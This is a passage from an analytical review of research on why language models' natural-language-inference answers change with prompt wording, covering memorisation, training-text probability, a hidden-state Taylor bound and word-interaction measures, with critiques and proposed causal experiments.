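These habits can make a model look much better at NLI than it is. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, text-davinci-003 scored 85.0 on the Levy/Holt pairs whose correct label agreed with its memory of the hypothesis, but 10.8 on the rest.

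The model's memory of the hypothesis and the frequencies of the words can't by themselves explain why an answer changes from "entailment" to "neutral" when only the instruction changes, because both stay the same. They could still contribute indirectly. If the premise favours one answer and memory favours another, the model may be close to undecided, and a small influence from the wording could then determine the answer.

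Some wordings may also make a model more likely to answer from memorized facts. For example, "Is it true that HYPOTHESIS?" looks more like a factual question than "PREMISE, so HYPOTHESIS" does. If so, the choice of prompt should affect accuracy most on hypotheses that the model already treats as true, and replacing names with placeholders should reduce the effect. McKenna and colleagues didn't test this, because they picked the best of four templates for each model and setting and then used only that one.

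In one test, text-davinci-003 was told to ignore whether the statements were true. It then answered "entailment" slightly less often overall, but the gap in that rate between hypotheses it treated as true and other hypotheses hardly changed. The gap went from 22.5 to 21.4 points with random premises and from 14.0 to 16.5 with the original ones. Because only one wording was tested, it is unclear whether the model was unable to stop relying on memorized information or didn't apply the instruction to it.

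### Training to predict text

Language models first learn to predict the next word of internet text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) expected this training to affect other tasks too, so that a model would do better when the text involved is probable, even if the task has one exact answer. They tested the June 2023 versions of gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, such as reversing a list of words and decoding simple ciphers, but did not test NLI.

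Their argument uses Bayes' rule. The best continuation of an input is the one that maximises

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

How probable an output is in general affects a model's answer only when the model is uncertain which output fits the input. It then leans towards the more probable outputs. For example, GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 53% of the time when the answer was a jumble of words.

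Two of their experiments varied the wording of a question. In the first, the models had to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. One prompt gave only the arithmetic, another began by saying the task was to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and a third began with an uninformative sentence, "In this task, you must return an answer based on an input." The inputs were all above 500 and not multiples of ten, to make it less likely that the models had memorised the answers.

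Both models did much better when the prompt mentioned Celsius. They also did significantly better with the uninformative sentence than with the arithmetic alone. For the input 842, where the correct answer is 1547.6, GPT-4 gave 1517.6 with the arithmetic alone, 1537.6 with the uninformative sentence and 1547.6 with the mention of Celsius.

The second experiment asked for the product of two three-digit numbers. GPT-4's accuracy depended on how the numbers were written:

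| Format | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 294 | 46 |
| Lower-case words | two hundred ninety-three | 39 |
| Capitals | TWO HUNDRED NINETY-THREE | 35 |
| Alternating capitals | tWo HuNdReD nInEtY-tHrEe | 17 |

Only the differences between alternating capitals and the other three formats were statistically significant for GPT-4.

The argument about probability fits the results for Celsius and alternating capitals well, because internet text seldom contains the Celsius formula outside temperature conversion or numbers in alternating capitals. It does not predict that the uninformative sentence would help. McCoy and colleagues take that effect as a sign that models work with sequences of words more than with ideas, but this mostly restates the finding.

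The general claim that probable wordings work better has only partial support. The probability of the correct output made a significant difference in every task in which the researchers varied it. The probability of the input usually made little difference, and less probable inputs sometimes gave better results. For example, GPT-4 was slightly better at counting emojis than at counting letters.

The rot-13 cipher moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so encoding and decoding are the same operation. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences correctly and encoded only 21%. Decoding produces normal English, while encoding produces strings of letters that are rare in the model's training data.

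Because an NLI instruction is part of the input and the label is the output, these results suggest that label words should matter more than the phrasing of the instruction, which is what Webson and Pavlick found for RTE. The results also make it less surprising that Leidinger and colleagues found no consistent advantage for more probable instructions.

When GPT-4 failed to decode a message, its answer sometimes included words related to the instructions, an effect that could also be relevant to NLI. For example, after a prompt that mentioned ciphers and decoding, it answered "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time" instead of "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time".

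In NLI, the word "false" in an instruction might similarly make "contradiction" more probable. This could partly explain why the models in the SNLI experiment usually gave more "contradiction" answers when told to look for information that makes the hypothesis false. But a model might also give more of these answers because it understood and followed the instruction. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could put "false" in an irrelevant sentence, such as a remark about a false ceiling, and check whether "contradiction" answers still increase.

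McCoy and colleagues left instruction tuning out of their analysis because they reasoned that it is much shorter than the initial training and so probably shapes a model less. This is a reasonable starting point, but it leaves a serious gap in an explanation of how models respond to instructions.

### A bound on the difference between two prompts

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to explain the effect with calculus. Each layer of a model turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state. Liu and Chu treat the rest of the model after a given layer as a smooth function that converts that layer's hidden state into the log probability of a given next token, *y*.

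Take two prompts with the same meaning and call their hidden states h₀ and h₁. The difference between them is Δh = h₁ − h₀. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a curve by a straight line near a known point, and here it gives

log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) = g · Δh + remainder

The gradient g lists how quickly the log probability of *y* changes as each number in h₀ changes. The dot means multiplying matching entries of g and Δh and adding the products. For small Δh, the remainder shrinks roughly with the square of the distance between the two states, so it is negligible if they are close enough.

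Liu and Chu drop the remainder and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two lists can't be larger than the product of their lengths:

|log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

On the right-hand side, ‖g‖ measures how strongly the model's output responds to small changes in the hidden state, and ‖Δh‖ measures how far the rewording moved that state. If either were close to zero, the model would give *y* nearly the same probability under both prompts.

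They calculated both quantities for 11 open models with at most 4 billion parameters each. They used 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets and the 12 templates that Zhuo and colleagues used to test PromptSensiScore. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to compensate, so the bound rose.

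Liu and Chu trained an image classifier for comparison, and its representations of pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of the network. They conclude that language models are sensitive to prompt wording because the models spread equivalent prompts apart instead of grouping them.

The comparison between the image classifier and the language models isn't quite fair. The researchers scaled the image classifier's vectors to length one before measuring distances. They can't have done so for the language models, where the distance is 70, because two vectors of length one are never more than 2 apart. If hidden states get longer from layer to layer, the distance between them can grow even when they point in increasingly similar directions. A distance of 70 also makes the straight-line approximation doubtful. Without the remainder term, the right-hand side is a bound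 on the approximation and not on the real change.

#### Why the bound can't pick the winning label

Even an exact bound would only limit the size of a change. Suppose a hidden state consisted of two numbers and the gradient for "maybe" were (3, −4), which has length 5. The three invented rewordings below each move the state by a distance of 0.5, so the bound is 2.5 for all of them. The model initially gives "maybe" a probability of 5%.

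| Rewording | Δh | Change in log probability | New probability of "maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.4, 0.3) | 0 | 5% |
| B | (0.3, −0.4) | +2.5 | 61% |
| C | (−0.3, 0.4) | −2.5 | 0.4% |

Rewording B could turn a wrong answer into "maybe", C would make "maybe" almost impossible, and A would not change it. The bound is the same because it depends only on the lengths of the two lists, not their directions.

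It also concerns one token at a time, whereas an NLI answer depends on a competition between labels. To predict whether the answer switches from label *a* to label *b*, one needs the lead of *a* over *b* after the rewording:

new lead ≈ log P(a | h₀) − log P(b | h₀) + (gₐ − g_b) · Δh

The answer switches if the lead becomes negative. This calculation uses the same approximation as the bound but keeps the direction of the change. Liu and Chu calculated bounds for both correct and incorrect options and found similar trends, so the bounds are of little use for predicting which option will gain.

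#### The evidence for the bound

Liu and Chu compared the bound, averaged over layers, with PromptSensiScore, which measures how often a model's answer is right under one prompt and wrong under another. The two rose together within each model family. Liu and Chu call the correlation strong in the abstract but give no coefficient in the text, and each family has only two or three models. PromptSensiScore also depends on accuracy, so differences in ability between small and large models may explain part of the correlation.

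In a more direct test, Liu and Chu ran a model on one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from an equivalent prompt, and let the model continue. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen1.5, the average difference in log probability between the two prompts was 2.49, or a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the model reduced the difference to 1.66, compared with 1.06 halfway through and 0.73 three-quarters of the way through.

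They regard this as confirmation that distance causes sensitivity. The experiment intervenes on the model, which the other three papers don't do, but its outcome was close to guaranteed. If they had copied one prompt's entire hidden state into the other, the later layers would have received identical input and the difference would have been zero. They presumably copied only part of it, perhaps the numbers for the last token, but that should also bring the outputs closer together, whatever the reason for the original difference. A stronger test would move the state by the same distance in different directions and check whether the answers change as the gradient predicts.

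For one model and one starting prompt, the gradient is fixed, so the bound depends only on the distance. This allowed Liu and Chu to compare kinds of edit. In most cases, typing errors moved the hidden state farthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and then paraphrases. Kamal and colleagues, who counted changed answers in other models, did not find that spelling mistakes mattered more than paraphrases. (On whether rearranging a template moves the state farther than swapping in synonyms, Liu and Chu's main text and appendix give opposite answers.)

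They also found that in nine of the 11 models, the template accounted for more of the variation in the next token's raw score than the question did. A template could do this without changing any answers, by raising the scores of all the options by the same amount.

### Interactions between words

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, published in 2026 by a group at Tongji University, breaks a model's output into contributions from combinations of words. The researchers hide some of the words in a question and its options behind a special token, and record the score of the correct answer each time:

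v = log [p ÷ (1 − p)]

Here p is the probability of the correct answer. The interaction of a set of words S is the part of the score that appears only when all of them are visible:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

The sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty one, and v(T) is the score when only the words in T are visible. For two words, the sum is the score with both visible, minus the scores with each one alone, plus the score with neither.

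Suppose the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis is "The pets are sitting on a couch", and the correct label is contradiction. The invented scores below are for two prompts that differ only in layout, with all the words except "running" and "sitting" left in place.

| Visible words | Score with prompt A | Score with prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| "running" only | −0.8 | 0.6 |
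| "sitting" only | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Interaction of the two | 2.2 | 0.2 |

Both prompts lead to the same final score, equivalent to an 82% probability of "contradiction". With prompt A, the score depends on the combination of "running" and "sitting", as it should. With prompt B, most of the score comes from the two words' separate effects, so the model might also answer "contradiction" when a dog is sitting and nothing conflicts with that. Comparing the final answers would not reveal this difference.

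To measure sensitivity, the Tongji group compares each interaction under two prompts, keeping only those that are large under at least one of them. For an interaction that is I under one prompt and J under the other, after rescaling,

sensitivity = |I − J| ÷ [(|I| + |J|) ÷ 2]

and the model's score is the average over interactions, questions and pairs of prompts. The score runs from 0 to 2. In one of the group's examples, a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction of "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.6242 to 0.6076 when the template changed, for a sensitivity of 0.03. The interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.5175 to −0.0594, for a sensitivity of 2. Any change of sign gives the maximum of 2, even if both values are small.

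#### Fifty models and four factors

The group applied this measure to 50 open models, using multiple-choice questions and five templates that differed only in capitals and punctuation. Scores ranged from 1.268 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct to 1.752 for the 7-billion-parameter base version of Mistral. Models with lower scores tended to give more consistent answers across templates. But even when an answer stayed the same, most of the large interactions changed sign or at least doubled or halved in size.

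The researchers link four factors to lower sensitivity: supervised fine-tuning (such as instruction tuning), larger size, a dense architecture, and solved examples in the prompt. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. The table gives a typical comparison and an exception for three of the factors.

| Factor | Typical comparison | Exception |
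|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Llama 3, 8 billion: 1.655 before, 1.473 after | OLMoE: 1.711 before, 1.723 after |
| Size | Qwen2.5-Instruct: 1.684 at 0.5 billion, 1.268 at 72 billion | Base OLMo: 1.632 at 1 billion, 1.699 at 7 billion |
| Dense architecture | Qwen3-Instruct: 1.484 for the dense 4-billion model, 1.580 for a mixture of experts using 3 billion at a time | Base Mistral: 1.752 for the dense model, 1.695 for the mixture |

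Fine-tuning is the best-supported explanation. In 14 of 15 pairs of models with the same initial training, the fine-tuned model had the lower score. Comparisons of size and architecture are less controlled because the models may also differ in their data and training. The group reports that mixtures of experts remained more sensitive than dense models with a similar number of active parameters, and suggests that a small change to the template may send the text through different experts.

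Solved examples lowered sensitivity in every model the group tested, and the first example had the largest effect in most of them. The examples may not account for the whole reduction, because the few-shot prompts also included an instruction, missing from the basic zero-shot templates, to choose the best answer and give only its letter. On MNLI, examples made text-davinci-003's accuracy vary more across the three Fudan prompts, so they don't always reduce sensitivity by every measure.

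All four factors mainly stabilised interactions among a few words and had much less effect on interactions among many. The researchers propose this as the common mechanism. But arithmetic may explain part of the pattern. An interaction of two words combines four scores, while one of ten words combines 1,024. If each score shifted slightly and independently, the ten-word interaction would be 16 times as noisy as the two-word one.

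The researchers prove that the interactions always add up exactly to the model's output score. But the proof works for any function of the visible words, even a table of random numbers, so it doesn't show that a model works this way. The largest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to reproduce the output closely, which is better evidence. The method never hides the words of the template, so it describes how a model's use of the question changes but doesn't explain why a particular capital letter or colon changed it.

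Later tests on open-ended tasks, with paraphrases and reordered instructions, led to the same conclusions about the four factors. None of the main experiments used NLI data.

#### A disagreement about distance

The Tongji group also measured the distance between final hidden states, which is central to Liu and Chu's explanation, and judged it unreliable. Fine-tuning lowered the distance in only nine of the 15 pairs. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, for example, the distance rose from 34 to 41 while the interaction score fell from 1.555 to 1.499.

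This shows that distance alone is a poor basis for comparing models, but it doesn't refute the bound. The bound multiplies the distance by the gradient, so a model could spread prompts farther apart and still respond less to the difference. The group's reasoning is also a little circular, because it faults distance partly for disagreeing with the group's own measure. Checking both measures against the share of answers that change would be a fairer test.

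### What a causal explanation would have to predict

A causal explanation of prompt sensitivity must predict which answers a new prompt will change, towards which label, and when rewording will have no effect. Changing the proposed cause while keeping everything else the same should also change the model's sensitivity by about the predicted amount. The claim that small prompt changes can have large effects is compatible with almost any result.

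Each of the four explanations could lead to such a prediction. If some prompts encourage recall, the differences between prompts should shrink when placeholders replace familiar names. If the frequency of a phrasing matters, researchers could count phrasings in the published training data of an open model, predict which prompts will work best, and train a second copy with the frequencies changed. Sadrieh's comparison of models trained on one wording with models trained on several comes closest to this experiment, although it varied the instruction-tuning data and not the pretraining text.

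For hidden states, one could use the formula above to predict each label's expected lead, then check the prediction on templates not used to develop the method. The interaction scores could be tested similarly. If a model's interactions for a sentence pair are unstable across two prompts, its answer for that pair should be more likely to change under a third.

An experiment also needs to distinguish between explanations that predict the same result. An instruction to look for contradictions might produce more "contradiction" answers because the model obeys it, because a word in it makes that label more probable, or because it resembles training examples that had this label. Researchers could separate the first two explanations by testing an irrelevant sentence that contains the same word, and could check the third by searching for similar examples in an open model whose tuning data is known.

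Outsiders can't run most of these tests on GPT-3.5. McKenna et al. and McCoy et al. could study it because they mainly needed its written answers. Computing gradients or reading hidden states requires the model's weights, which OpenAI has not released. Computing interactions requires the probability of the correct answer for every combination of hidden words, which for ten words means 1,024 probabilities per prompt. For the older models, OpenAI's interface reported only the most probable tokens, and hiding words could easily push the correct label off that list.

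The training data, including the instructions used for tuning, is equally inaccessible, so McKenna and colleagues relied on word counts from books and on the model's answers about what was true, and McCoy and colleagues estimated frequencies from C4, a public collection of web text. The two text-davinci models are also offline, so researchers can no longer run even those tests that need only written answers from them.

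The published scores can still be evidence against an explanation. Without examples, the choice among the three Fudan prompts changed text-davinci-002's scores far more than text-davinci-003's. Unless the selection of prompts accounts for all of that difference, neither remembered facts nor the frequencies of internet text can fully explain the effect of prompt choice, because both come from the initial training that the two models shared through their common base model.
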